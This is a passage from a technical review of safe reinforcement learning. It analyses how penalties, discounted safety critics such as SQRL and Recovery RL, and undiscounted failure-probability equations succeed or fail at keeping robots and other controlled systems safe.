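| Navigation with a point robot | 80.6 | 89.4 | 94.3 |
| Navigation with a car | 79.9 | 89.4 | 99.1 |

The probability limit also gave higher returns than the cost limit in both navigation tasks, 6.8 against 5.6 for the point robot and 14.6 against 7.9 for the car. The difference for the point robot is small compared with the standard deviation between evaluations, which was about 6. The Safety Gym comparison involves different learning algorithms, so the type of limit may not explain the whole gap.

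The target in the landing experiment was 95% safety. By Markov's inequality, a policy that met a visit limit of 0.05 would have been safe in at least 95% of episodes. The cost-limited policies were safe in only 89.0% of episodes, so either training failed to enforce that limit or the experiment used a looser one. The result is evidence that the probability limit was easier to train with, but it does not contradict the proof that the visit limit is stricter.

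By contrast, Mestres and colleagues found that training tended to stall with a probability limit, which their method also accepts. They suspect that a single yes-or-no signal per episode gave the learner too little information, and they used a discounted cost in their robot experiments instead.

### How large a penalty must be

A designer can also skip the limit and subtract a fixed penalty for failure from the reward. Paternain and colleagues prove that the two approaches give the same trade-off between reward and safety if the policy can take any form and some policy stays strictly within the limit. For each cost limit, some penalty weight makes the best penalised total, after an adjustment for the limit, equal to the best return under the limit. They add that the relation between the limit and the weight is not simple and that the limit is often much easier to specify.

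Even the right penalty weight may not produce the right policy. Suppose a fast route earns 10 and fails with probability 0.2, while a slow route earns 5 and never fails. With a failure limit of 0.1, the best policy picks each route half the time and earns 7.5. If the limit is replaced by a penalty for failure, the learner always takes the fast route when the penalty is below 25 and the slow route when it is above 25. At exactly 25, every mix of the two routes scores the same, so the learner may not settle on the half-and-half mix. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) similarly warn in *Safe Value Functions* that a penalty should not be expected to recover the solutions of a problem that permits some risk.

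A penalty works better when the probability limit is zero. Massiani and colleagues study deterministic systems, in which an action always has the same result, and prove that some finite penalty makes the best policy avoid failure wherever that is possible. That policy is also the best of all the safe ones, and any larger penalty works equally well. They note that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute.

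Thomas and colleagues give a formula for a sufficient penalty, also for deterministic systems, under an additional assumption. Once an action has made failure unavoidable, the system must enter an unsafe state within H steps. Rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and the program deducts C at every step from the first entry onwards. At best, an action that makes failure unavoidable earns r_max for H steps and then −C forever, which is worth

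(r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H) / (1 − γ)

An action that keeps the system safe allows it to earn at least r_min forever, which is worth r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is better in every case if the first value is below the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and solving for C gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 0.11 if H is 10, but about 151 if H is 500. The second figure is equivalent to a single penalty of about 15,100 at the first entry, in a problem where the discounted return can never exceed 100. The penalty has to grow this much because discounting shrinks it over the steps between the decision that made failure unavoidable and the failure itself.

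A penalty that is large enough for a short delay before failure can be too small for a slightly longer one. Suppose the designer sets C to 0.11, but some action leads to an unavoidable failure 20 steps later. That action can be worth up to 9.2, so the learner will choose it over a safe alternative that earns less than about 0.09 per step. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set H to 10 and calculated C from the lowest and highest rewards observed so far. Larger fixed penalties led to fewer violations but slower progress on the task.

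Very large penalties also cause practical problems, although in theory they do no harm. Massiani and colleagues mention poor exploration and numerical difficulties. When Mestres and colleagues raised the penalties for their drone, training with a standard algorithm became unstable. On a humanoid squatting task, the same algorithm with a well-chosen penalty was about as safe and successful as their constrained method. However, the right penalty varied greatly between tasks, and they had no way to choose it in advance.

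### Penalties when outcomes are random

If outcomes are random, a safe action may still carry some risk, and a higher penalty then reduces its value too. Thomas and colleagues outline an extension for this case, which they did not test. They call an action irrecoverable if even the safest behaviour afterwards leads to failure with probability at least b, and they assume that failure then comes within H steps with probability at least q. Their main condition is

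C > (r_max(1 − qγ^H) − (1 − b)r_min) / (qγ^H − b)

and it makes sense only if qγ^H is greater than b. With b = 0.01, q = 0.9 and H = 10, a penalty of 0.24 is enough for rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, and it also meets a second condition in their derivation. With H = 500, qγ^H is 0.006, which is below b, so the argument does not provide a penalty of any size.

Thomas and colleagues also remark that q can never exceed b, which would mean the condition could never be met. This is true if the safest behaviour after some action fails with probability exactly b. The condition can be met only in problems with a gap, where every action is either clearly safer than b or clearly more dangerous.

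When every policy has some chance of failing, no penalty can bring the failure probability to zero. If the penalty applies only at the first entry into an unsafe state, raising it makes the learner give more weight to minimising the discounted failure value v and less to reward. Suppose one policy fails in 10% of episodes, always at step 10, and another fails in every episode at step 500. With γ = 0.99, their discounted values are 0.090 and 0.007, so raising the penalty increasingly favours the policy that always fails.

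## Discounted safety critics in practice

Penalties and cost limits change a policy gradually during training, but a filter can also stop a dangerous action just before the system takes it. A safety critic scores each proposed action, and the filter rejects those that score above a threshold. Several systems from 2020 and 2021 established this pattern with heavily discounted scores. At the settings of three of them, even with a perfectly accurate critic, the filter would let through an action that made failure certain if the failure was at least 3 to 11 steps away, depending on the task.

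### How SQRL scores and filters actions

Srinivasan and colleagues' method, SQRL ("safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning"), has two training phases. In the first, a simulated robot practises an easy version of its task in a setting where failures do no harm, and the critic learns from those failures. In the second, the robot learns a harder version while the critic screens its actions. A four-legged robot, for example, practised walking at 0.3 metres per second before it had to walk at 0.4.

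The only safety information is a label I(s), which is 1 if the state s is unsafe and 0 otherwise. A state is unsafe if, say, the robot has fallen or dropped an object. The program records each action a, the state s′ that follows and an action a′ that the policy would take there. It then moves the critic's score for the action, Q(s, a), towards the target

I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × Q(s′, a′)

The target is 1 if s is unsafe and γ times the next score otherwise. The factor 1 − I(s) removes everything after the first unsafe state, so the critic counts only the first entry. This works even if the data continue after a failure, as some do in *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), which uses the same target.

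When failure is certain to come k steps after an action, an accurate discounted critic scores the action γ^k. Srinivasan and colleagues say they use a discount to limit how far back the failure signal travels. In most of their tasks γ is 0.7, so a certain failure scores 0.17 when it is five steps away and 0.03 when it is ten steps away.

To choose an action, the program samples several from the policy, discards those that score above the threshold ε, and picks from the rest, favouring those that are more likely under the policy. If it has discarded them all, it takes the one with the lowest score. During the practice phase, it instead looks for actions that score just below the threshold, to give the critic more data about the boundary between safe and unsafe.

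The method reduced failures in simulation. On a navigation task with lava pits, the agent fell into the lava 1% of the time. A walking robot fell about 5% of the time while learning, roughly a third as often as with the same algorithm without a critic. A robot hand that rotated a cube dropped it less often than with any other method tested, although the unconstrained algorithm performed the task better.

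### What a threshold lets through

An accurate critic lets an action that leads to certain failure through the filter if γ^k ≤ ε. Taking logarithms gives

k ≥ ln ε / ln γ

For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 21.9, so the filter accepts an action that is certain to lead to failure if the failure is at least 22 steps away. With SQRL's usual γ of 0.7, it accepts such an action if the failure is at least 7 steps away.

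The filter also accepts a persistent small risk. Setting the formula for the discounted value under a constant hazard equal to ε shows that the highest hazard rate it lets through is

h = ε(1 − γ) / (γ(1 − ε))

The table applies both formulas to the published settings of three systems. Recovery RL, by Thananjeyan and colleagues, uses the same critic target as SQRL but adds a second policy, which takes over whenever the first proposes an action that the critic scores above the threshold. This recovery policy learns to minimize the critic's score. MESA combines Recovery RL with a critic trained on data from several versions of an environment, so that the critic adapts quickly to a new version, such as one in which the robot has a disabled joint.

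| System and task | γ | ε | Certain failure passes from | Highest constant hazard that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQRL, walking robot and cube rotation | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 steps | 4.8% per step |
| SQRL, navigation between lava pits | 0.65 | 0.1 | 6 steps | 6.0% |
| Recovery RL, Navigation 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 6 steps | 10.7% |
| Recovery RL, Navigation 2 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 4 steps | 13.5% |
| Recovery RL, maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 3 steps | 17.6% |
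| Recovery RL, lifting a block out of a group | 0.75 | 0.25 | 5 steps | 11.1% |
| Recovery RL, the same with a moving obstacle | 0.85 | 0.35 | 7 steps | 9.5% |
| Recovery RL, maze seen through images | 0.65 | 0.1 | 6 steps | 6.0% |
| Recovery RL, physical surgical robot | 0.55 | 0.05 | 6 steps | 4.3% |
| MESA, pole balancing and two-legged runner | 0.8 | 0.1 | 11 steps | 2.8% |
| MESA, four-legged runner and Navigation 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 6 steps | 10.7% |
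| MESA, Navigation 2 | 0.65 | 0.1 | 6 steps | 6.0% |

The Recovery RL rows describe the simpler version of the method. Another version, which plans with a learned model of the environment, used different settings on three tasks. Under those settings, an action that is certain to lead to failure passes the safety check if the failure is at least 6 to 9 steps away, depending on the task.

These distances are short compared with the episodes. SQRL's walking robot has episodes of 500 steps, and the filter can rule out only failures that are certain to happen within the next six steps.

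### Passing every check and still failing

Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of failing at every step and can never reach permanent safety. With γ = 0.9, an accurate critic gives it a score of 0.083 at every step, so a filter with a threshold of 0.1 never blocks its actions. The policy is still certain to fail eventually, after 100 steps on average. At SQRL's usual settings, the filter would allow a chance of failure of up to 4.8% per step. A robot at that limit would fail after 21 steps on average, and its chance of surviving a 500-step episode would be less than one in ten billion.

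Srinivasan and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for their filter, but it limits only the discounted probability of failure, which is below 0.1 in these examples. The proof assumes that the critic is exact, that its training data cover whatever the robot meets later, and that a safe alternative always exists. It also assumes that any action that can lead directly to an unsafe state does so with probability greater than ε, so it does not cover a steady 1% hazard.

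Even when all these assumptions hold, a policy can pass every check and still be certain to fail eventually. Suppose a robot has to jump a gap every 20 steps, with a 12% chance of falling each time. With γ = 0.7, the score just before a jump is 0.7 × 0.12, or 0.084, plus a negligible amount for later jumps. The score is lower at all other steps. The filter therefore accepts every action, yet the robot falls in 96% of 500-step episodes. The proof assumes that the filter removes any action with an immediate risk above ε, but a single step of discounting lowers the score for a 12% risk below ε.

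If the real SQRL robot fell in 5% of its 500-step episodes, its average hazard was about 0.0001 per step, more than 400 times lower than the highest hazard the filter would accept. We can therefore infer very little from the threshold of 0.1 about how often the robot fails.

Srinivasan and colleagues tuned the discount and the threshold for the best performance in the practice phase, and Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned both to maximise the number of successes per violation. The threshold still controls how cautious a system is. In the task with lava pits, the SQRL agent took the long way round when ε was 0.05 and the direct route between the pits when it was 0.2. But someone willing to accept a 5% chance of failure can't simply set ε to 0.05.

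### Evidence about the choice of discount

These papers contain little evidence about how the discount affects failures, because neither varies it. Srinivasan and colleagues varied the threshold and compared a critic that kept learning from fresh data with one that did not. Fresh data made failures less frequent during practice and improved task performance later. Luo and colleagues varied the amount of data from the new environment and the type of joint damage. MESA worked nearly as well with a quarter of the data, but did worse with an eighth.

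Thananjeyan and colleagues map the critic's scores in their navigation tasks under different discount factors γ. With a higher γ, scores increase more gradually as the agent approaches an obstacle, so the warning comes earlier. If γ is too high, high scores spread over so much of the map that safe and unsafe places become hard to tell apart. The maps are evidence of what the critic learns, but they do not show how many collisions each discount factor would cause.

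Recovery RL's comparison with earlier methods does not isolate the effect of the discount either. Recovery RL tuned γ and ε for its own method and used the same values for the other methods with a safety critic. In simulation, it achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method. That supports having a separate recovery policy at these settings, but another method might have done better with a discount tuned for it.

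They also recorded whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. For the simpler version of Recovery RL, the results were:

| Task | Share of violations with the recovery policy in control |
|---|---|
| Maze | 83% |
| Lifting a block out of a group | 95% |
| The same with a moving obstacle | 55% |
| Maze seen through images | 72% |
| Physical surgical robot | 0% |

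In the maze and the first block task, the critic usually raised the alarm before the violation, but the recovery policy could not prevent it. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that an alarm that comes too late also counts as a recovery policy failure in these figures. We would expect late alarms from a short horizon. At the maze settings, an accurate critic rejects certain failure only when it is one or two steps away, which leaves little time to steer. On the physical robot, the critic gave no alarm before any of the violations. However, a critic that had learned inaccurate scores could produce the same results, so they do not prove that the discount was the cause.

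The same paper suggests that the alarm could summon a human supervisor when a recovery policy is hard to learn. With settings like these, the supervisor would have only a few time steps to react.

### Overestimating the danger on purpose

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train the critic to overestimate danger because it may otherwise give wrongly low danger scores to actions that are rare in its data. They add a term to the training objective that raises the scores of actions the current policy is likely to choose and lowers the scores of actions in the recorded data. The net increase is largest for actions that the policy is likely to choose but that are rare in the data.

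Raising the critic's estimates protects against a lack of data but does not correct for the discount. The size of the increase depends on how the policy's actions differ from the recorded ones, not on how late a failure comes. With γ = 0.99, the correct discounted score for a certain failure 500 steps away is 0.0066, and doubling it gives only 0.013.

The threshold does more to extend the filter's reach. Bharadhwaj and colleagues calculate it from an accepted failure probability per episode, χ, and the average number of failures per episode in the previous round of training:

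ε = (1 − γ) × (χ − recent failures per episode)

In the main experiments, γ is 0.99 and χ is 0.03, so the threshold is at most 0.0003. An accurate critic would therefore reject any action certain to lead to failure within 807 steps, which is longer than the 500-step episodes.

A discounted filter has only one threshold for immediate and distant failures, so a designer who lowers it to catch distant failures also blocks small immediate risks. At the lowered threshold, the filter rejects any action with more than about a 0.03% chance of immediate failure. The highest constant hazard that passes is about 0.000003 per step, or a failure in 0.15% of episodes, although the designer was willing to accept 3%.

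If recent failures reach 3%, the threshold is zero or negative and rejects practically every action. The program then chooses the lowest-scoring of 100 sampled actions. According to the description of the implementation, it does the same when some samples pass, so the threshold doesn't affect the choice and the critic only ranks the actions.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove that the failure probability stays below χ throughout training, with high probability, if the critic overestimates danger enough. But the proof relies on an inequality for discounted totals, while their definition of failure probability has no discount. At the experimental settings, their condition would also require the critic to overestimate the difference between an action's score and the average score in its state by at least 28. They cap scores at 1, so the overestimate cannot exceed 2, and the guarantee does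 not cover the experiments.

In experiments on five simulated tasks, the method's failure rates were up to 50% lower than those of earlier methods, with similar or better task performance. Failures still occurred when χ was zero, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute mainly to errors in the critic early in training. After about 500 episodes, average failures quickly dropped below the chosen limit. These are counts of actual failures, so the discount does not distort them.

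### When a short horizon is enough

The filter checks the policy again at every step, so it does not have to detect a failure from the start of an episode. Suppose a robot is heading for a failure 500 steps away but can avoid it until 10 steps before. A filter with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 accepts the early actions, then rejects the one that would make the failure unavoidable. The critic's horizon only has to cover the time between the last chance to avoid the failure and the failure.

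A car that needs three seconds to stop needs 30 steps if it makes ten decisions a second. With γ = 0.9, a certain crash 30 steps away has a score of 0.042, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so the filter accepts the action that makes the crash unavoidable. By the time the score rises above 0.1, no action can prevent the crash. If the car makes 100 decisions a second, the same three seconds are 300 steps, and the designer would have to raise γ from 0.9 to about 0.99 to look equally far ahead in seconds.

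When the filter rejects an action, the system must also find a safe alternative. SQRL searches among actions sampled from its policy, while Recovery RL trains a separate policy to choose one. Neither method can prevent failure if every available action leads to it.

Checking a safety critic's score repeatedly works best when danger becomes more visible as it gets closer, as when a robot approaches a wall. If the chance of failure is the same at every step, the score is the same one step before a failure as it was a hundred steps earlier, so repeated checks give no warning that the failure is near.

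Where these conditions hold, a short horizon helps by limiting how much error the critic accumulates. Each target contains the critic's own estimate for the next step, so its errors carry over from one step to the next. If every update adds a small error b, the total error can reach b/(1 − γ). For b = 0.005, that is 0.017 with γ = 0.7 but 0.5 with γ = 0.99, which is five times a threshold of 0.1.

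A short horizon also helps while the policy is still bad. A robot that can barely walk will probably fall eventually whatever it does now, so its probability of ever falling is close to 1 for every action, and a filter on that probability would reject everything. The discounted score still distinguishes an action that leads to a fall in two steps from one that leads to a fall in fifty. Even with the discount, Srinivasan and colleagues found that their critic overestimated the risk early in training and rejected most safe actions. They therefore calculated its targets with actions from the unfiltered policy.

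### Critics with little or no discount

A critic can avoid this problem without a discount if it assumes the best possible behaviour after the current action instead of the current policy's behaviour. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) uses such a critic. A dead end is a state from which a bad outcome eventually follows whatever the system does. The critic receives −1 when an episode ends badly and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 1. If its score for an action is accurate, the negative of that score is the lowest probability of a bad ending that any later behaviour could achieve.

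Some methods use the probability that an action leads to a bad ending to limit how often the policy may choose that action. If this probability is at least 0.8 even under the best later behaviour, the policy may choose the action with probability at most 0.2. The limit is the same whether the bad ending comes after 5 steps or 500.

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to intensive care in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*. A treatment can affect whether a patient dies much later, so a horizon of a few steps would miss much of its effect. In records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they found evidence of dead ends and of differences between the treatments given and those their method classified as secure. No one can tell from such records what would have happened to the same patients under other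 treatments.

These critics score each action as if the best possible behaviour will follow, so they underestimate the failure probability of the policy actually in use. An action can get a low failure estimate because an expert could still recover, even though the current policy would not. This error is separate from the underestimate caused by discounting.

The method of Ganai and colleagues, described earlier, also assumes the safest policy but uses a discount factor slightly below 1, so the error is small for failures that are fairly close. A certain failure 30 steps away has a value of 0.74 with γ = 0.99, compared with 0.00002 with SQRL's γ = 0.7. The estimate only sets the balance between reward and safety, so an error changes that balance a little rather than allowing a forbidden action.

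More recent methods still discount the cost. The 2026 methods of Simsir and colleagues and of Li and colleagues use much the same quantity as the older critics, but they use it to train the policy and do not rely on a fixed threshold for each action.

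## Solving for the undiscounted probability

A program can also compute the eventual failure probability p with no discount. The equations may then have more than one solution, and the program loses a reliable way to tell when the calculation is close enough to finished.

### The equation and its false solutions

For a fixed policy, p is 1 in every unsafe state. In any other state s, it is the average of p over the possible next states:

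p(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) × p(s′)

where P(s′ | s) is the chance of moving from s to s′ under the policy. The robot's home leads only to itself, so any number c satisfies its equation, and the equation for the starting spot becomes

p = 0.001 × 1 + 0.001 × c + 0.998 × p

so p = 0.5 + 0.5c. The estimate of 0.65 that came from an initial guess of 0.3 for home is one of these false solutions. With c = 1, the robot appears certain to fail.

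A discount rules out false solutions because it makes the update a contraction, meaning that each update shrinks the largest difference between any two sets of guesses. Without a discount, the update only averages the differences over the possible next states, so a difference at a safe state that the policy never leaves doesn't shrink.

The same problem arises whenever the policy can settle into a group of safe states that it never leaves, as when a robot shuttles forever between a charger and a shelf. Each separate group adds its own arbitrary constant to the solution.

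The true p is the smallest non-negative solution. Suppose a program starts with 1 in the unsafe states and 0 everywhere else. After n updates, each state's value is its probability of failing within n steps. The starting values are no larger than any non-negative solution x. An update only takes averages, so it preserves this order, and it leaves x unchanged. The probability of failing within n steps therefore never exceeds x, however large n is, so p doesn't either.

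In the undiscounted equation of Li and colleagues, the value of a safe state is the average value of its successors, and the value of an unsafe state is 0. The probability of staying safe forever, 1 − p, is the largest solution that does not exceed 1. Zero everywhere is a solution however safe the policy is, so a program that starts from zero would stay there. The program has to start from 1 in the safe states.

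### Starting from zero or fixing the safe states

One fix, already used in the proof, is to start from zero. Another is to set p to zero in every state from which failure is impossible and never update those states. If the possible transitions are known, a backward search can identify these states. The search starts with the set of unsafe states, adds every state that can move into the set in one step, and repeats until there are no more to add. For the robot, this adds the starting spot but not home. Every state outside the final set has p = 0, and for a finite problem the remaining equations then have only one solution.

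The search requires a complete list of possible transitions, but not their probabilities. Suppose the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step at home. If it can never leave, it will eventually fail, so p is 1 both at home and at the starting spot. Omitting that transition, which is too rare to appear in most datasets, would give 0.5 at the starting spot instead of 1. A discounted value would barely change, so it is more stable but can't reveal the problem.

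Fixing home is not enough when the program is also choosing the policy. Suppose the robot can wait on its spot without any risk, and we want the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve. The answer is 0, because the robot can wait forever. With home fixed at zero, the equation is

p = min(p, 0.001 + 0.998 × p)

where the first value is for waiting and the second for carrying on as before. Every number from 0 to 0.5 satisfies it. Starting from zero still gives the right answer, but starting from 1 leads to 0.5.

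### When to stop

Starting from zero gives the right answer in the limit, but a program has to stop after a finite number of sweeps, where a sweep updates every state once. After n sweeps, the estimate for the robot is

0.5 × (1 − 0.998^n)

The first sweep changes the estimate by only 0.001, and later sweeps change it by less. A common rule is to stop once the largest change in a sweep falls below a tolerance. The table shows the results this rule would give for the robot.

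| Tolerance | Sweeps before stopping | Reported probability (true value 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.0001 | 1,152 | 0.450 |
| 0.00001 | 2,302 | 0.495 |
| 0.000001 | 3,452 | 0.4995 |

After each sweep, the remaining error is 499 times the change that sweep made to the estimate. Getting within 0.01 of the true value takes about 1,950 sweeps, and by then each sweep changes the estimate by only about 0.00002.

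With a discount, the remaining error is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the change in the latest sweep, or 99 times for γ = 0.99, so the program can set a safe tolerance in advance. Without a discount, the multiple depends on how slowly the system settles, which isn't available to the program. Stopping early also underestimates the probability of ever failing, as discounting does, because the value after n sweeps is the probability of failing within n steps.

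This problem has affected widely used probabilistic model checkers, which are programs that calculate such probabilities from a full description of a system. In *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, Baier, Klein and colleagues (2017) tested two that used the stopping rule based on the latest change. On a model with only 41 states, where the correct probability was 0.5, MRMC returned 0 and PRISM returned about 0.1943.

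Baier and colleagues explain the error with a chain of states in which each step either moves the system one place forward or sends it back to the start. Suppose a machine breaks after 20 bad steps in a row, each step is bad with probability 0.5, and one good step resets the count. The machine is certain to break eventually, after about two million steps on average. If all the estimates start at zero, the largest change in any estimate on the twentieth sweep is 0.5^20, slightly less than one in a million. A program with a tolerance of one in a million stops there and reports a failure probability of about one in a million, although the true value is 1.

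### Bounds from above and below

Baier and colleagues followed up on *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (Haddad and Monmege, 2016), which solves the stopping problem by running two calculations at once. One starts from 0 and rises towards p. The other starts from 1 in every state where failure is possible and falls towards p. Since p always lies between the two, the program can stop when they are close enough.

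For the robot, the lower bound is 0.5 × (1 − 0.998^n) and the upper bound is 0.5 × (1 + 0.998^n).

| Sweeps | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| 1,000 | 0.432 | 0.568 |
| 2,000 | 0.491 | 0.509 |
| 3,500 | 0.4995 | 0.5005 |

The lower bound counts episodes that have failed by step n. The upper bound also counts episodes in which the robot is still on its spot, so the gap between the bounds is the probability that the outcome is undecided at step n.

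The upper bound matters more for safety, because only an upper bound can show that the failure probability is below a limit. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), until about a decade earlier the standard method in popular model checkers gave only lower bounds and had no sound rule for stopping.

The acceptable gap between the bounds depends on how rare failure is. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) describes a rule that stops when the bounds differ by less than 2ε in every state, so their midpoint is within ε of the true probability. If p is 0.0001, a midpoint guaranteed only to within 0.01 is useless. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) describes a rule that uses the relative difference instead, often with a tolerance of 0.001 or 0.000001, which keeps the error small compared with p.

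Interval iteration works only if the program first removes the false solutions. If the upper calculation starts with 1 at home, home keeps that value and so does the robot's spot. Fixing home at zero solves this for a given policy. When the program chooses the policy, *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) points out that the upper bound is guaranteed to reach the true value only if no group of states, other than the final ones, lets a policy stay in it forever. The spot where the robot can wait is such a group. To find the lowest failure probability, Haddad and Monmege merge all these groups into a single state with value 0, which is correct because a policy that enters one can stay there and never fail. They use a different reduction for the highest failure probability, since a policy chosen to maximize that probability would not stay.

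After this preparation, they can also say how quickly the bounds meet. Let η be the smallest positive transition probability, and let I be a number of steps within which every policy has some chance of reaching a final group, wherever it starts. The chance of reaching one within I steps is then at least η^I, so the probability of being undecided after n × I steps is at most

(1 − η^I)^n

For the robot, η is 0.001 and I is 1. The formula guarantees a gap of at most 0.02 after about 3,900 sweeps, twice as many as it actually takes. For the machine that breaks after 20 bad steps, it guarantees the same gap only after about 82 million sweeps. That case needs no sweeps, because a check of the possible transitions shows that the machine can always still break and has no safe state to settle in, so p must be 1.

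The sweeps require the transition probabilities, but these need not be exact. Haddad and Monmege extend the method to models that give a range for each probability. If the robot's chance of failing at each step were known only to lie between 0.0005 and 0.0015, and its chance of getting home were still 0.001, its eventual failure probability would lie between 0.33 and 0.6. For small models, a program can avoid the stopping problem by solving the equations exactly, but Haddad and Monmege say exact methods do not seem to scale to large systems.

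### Learning from samples

A reinforcement learning program usually doesn't know the transition probabilities and has to learn from observed steps. After a move from s to s′, it adjusts its estimate by a fraction α of the difference between a target and the current value:

p(s) ← p(s) + α × (target − p(s))

The target is 1 if s′ is unsafe, 0 if the designer has marked s′ as permanently safe, and the current estimate p(s′) otherwise. If the policy is fixed and each state has its own table entry, the estimates converge to the true probabilities as long as the program keeps visiting every state, α shrinks at a suitable rate, and every episode eventually reaches an unsafe state or a marked safe one. If the designer hasn't marked home as safe, the result is right only if the estimate for home started at zero.

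A neural network can reach a false solution even if every estimate starts at zero, because training on one state also changes the estimates for others. Suppose that whenever training raises the estimate for the robot's spot, the estimate for home rises by half as much. Training on home can't correct this because the target for home is home's own estimate, so the error there is always zero. The estimates settle at 2/3 for the spot and 1/3 for home, which satisfy p = 0.5 + 0.5c. The average training error is then zero in both places, so it doesn't reveal that the solution is false.

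Marking home as safe or adding training examples that give it the value 0 would fix this case. In a large problem, the designer may know only some of the permanently safe states, and the network can still keep false values for the others.

Many simulations cut an episode off after a fixed number of steps. If the program treats the cutoff as a safe ending, with a target of 0, a limit of 100 steps lowers the estimate for the robot's spot to 0.09. This is the probability of failing within 100 steps, so the time limit acts much like a discount. To learn the probability of ever failing, the program should instead use its current estimate for the state where the episode was cut off as the target.

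### A critic that outputs only 0 or 1

False solutions are easier to deal with if the critic only has to say whether failure is avoidable. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, study systems in which each action has a fixed result. Their critic b(s, a) is 0 if the system can avoid failure forever after taking action a in state s, and 1 if it cannot. With i(s) equal to 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, it satisfies

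b(s, a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) × min b(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the minimum is over the actions a′ available there. An action is bad if the current state is already unsafe or if every continuation is bad.

This equation has no discount, and it can also have several solutions. One assigns 1 to every action in every state, which would mean that no action is safe. Castellano and colleagues prove that every other solution defines a safe region, the set of states where at least one action has the value 0. A policy that takes only such actions stays in the region forever and never fails. No state outside the region can reach it.

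A false solution can therefore label a safe state unsafe, but it can't label a state safe if failure is unavoidable from there. Suppose a robot can stay safe in either of two rooms with no door between them. The correct solution labels both rooms safe, while others label only one of them safe. If a door leads from the first room to the second, any solution that labels the second room safe must also label the first safe, because the robot could walk through the door to safety.

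Castellano and colleagues give their neural network, the critic, some examples known to be safe, to help it find a solution other than the one that labels everything unsafe. The program then runs episodes, choosing at random among the actions the critic classifies as safe, and uses the right-hand side of the equation to calculate a label for each recorded step. It keeps steps with labels of at least 0.5 as unsafe examples and trains the critic until it classifies both the safe and unsafe examples correctly. Because training changes the critic, the program recalculates the labels and repeats the process until the labels all agree with the critic's classifications. In their experience, the known safe examples helped prevent the critic from labelling everything unsafe.

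The binary critic was tested on a simulated pendulum that had to stay above the horizontal, with five possible levels of torque and episodes of up to 200 steps. The safe examples came from a small grid of positions and speeds near the upright position. The binary critic was compared with a critic that learns a discounted safety margin value, with γ = 0.9999. Across five training runs, the binary critic led to fewer failures during training. Afterwards, almost all of its episodes were safe even when the policy chose at random among the permitted actions. The safety margin critic was completely safe only with its strictest thresholds, which left the policy much less choice.

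These results come from one system with two state variables. Only the binary method is described as using known safe examples, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from removing the discount. The theorem also requires the equation to hold for every state and action, but training checks it only on the recorded steps, so a doomed state that the program has never visited can still get the wrong label.

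The method removes the need to choose a threshold for a discounted score, because an unavoidable failure should score 1 whether it is 5 steps away or 5,000. But the critic does not estimate a probability. If it had to output 1 whenever failure was possible, it would give the same score to the original robot, which fails with probability 0.5, and to a robot that fails once in a million episodes.

### False solutions for temporal-logic objectives

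Some tasks, such as "reach the base, stay there and never hit anything", combine avoiding danger with other requirements. Engineers can write these tasks in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen eventually, always or in a certain order. A program can then translate the statement into rewards, so that a policy's value approximates the probability that the policy satisfies the statement.

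A common translation into rewards uses two discount factors. The program tracks progress on the task and marks some states as accepting. An episode satisfies the statement if it visits these states infinitely often. An accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ_B and has the discount factor γ_B, while every other state gives no reward and has the discount factor γ. If γ is 1, a delay in reaching an accepting state does not reduce the return. Several published methods allow this choice, but *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) shows that it can produce false solutions to the Bellman equation.

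Their example has a starting state with two actions, one leading to an accepting state and the other to a non-accepting state, each of which repeats forever. The accepting state must have the value 1, but the non-accepting state can have any value c. If c is 2, the program chooses the action that is certain to fail the task. Limiting values to at most 1 would prevent this, but the two actions would still look equally good if c were 1. Overestimating the value of the non-accepting state is more dangerous than a false value for the robot's home, which makes a safe place look risky.

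Xuan and colleagues prove that the true value is the equation's only solution if γ is below 1, or if γ is 1 and the program sets the value to zero in every group of non-accepting states that the policy can enter but never leave. They warn that otherwise a program that learns without a model of the transitions may fail to converge, or may converge to the wrong answer. Finding all these groups of states again requires knowing which transitions are possible. The paper has no experiments.

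Whether this translation gives an undiscounted probability depends on which states are accepting. If the robot's task is to get home safely, only home is accepting. With γ = 1 and the unsafe state fixed at zero, the value of the starting spot is exactly 0.5, whatever γ_B is, because γ_B applies only after the robot gets home. If the task is never to fail, every safe state is accepting and γ_B applies at every safe step. The equation is then the same as the discounted safety equation of Li and colleagues, so setting γ to 1 makes no difference.

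### Turning a product into a sum

With a fixed time limit, every episode ends and the false solutions disappear. The remaining difficulty is that an episode is safe only if every step is safe, so the safety probability is the expected value of a product, while standard reinforcement learning adds up rewards.

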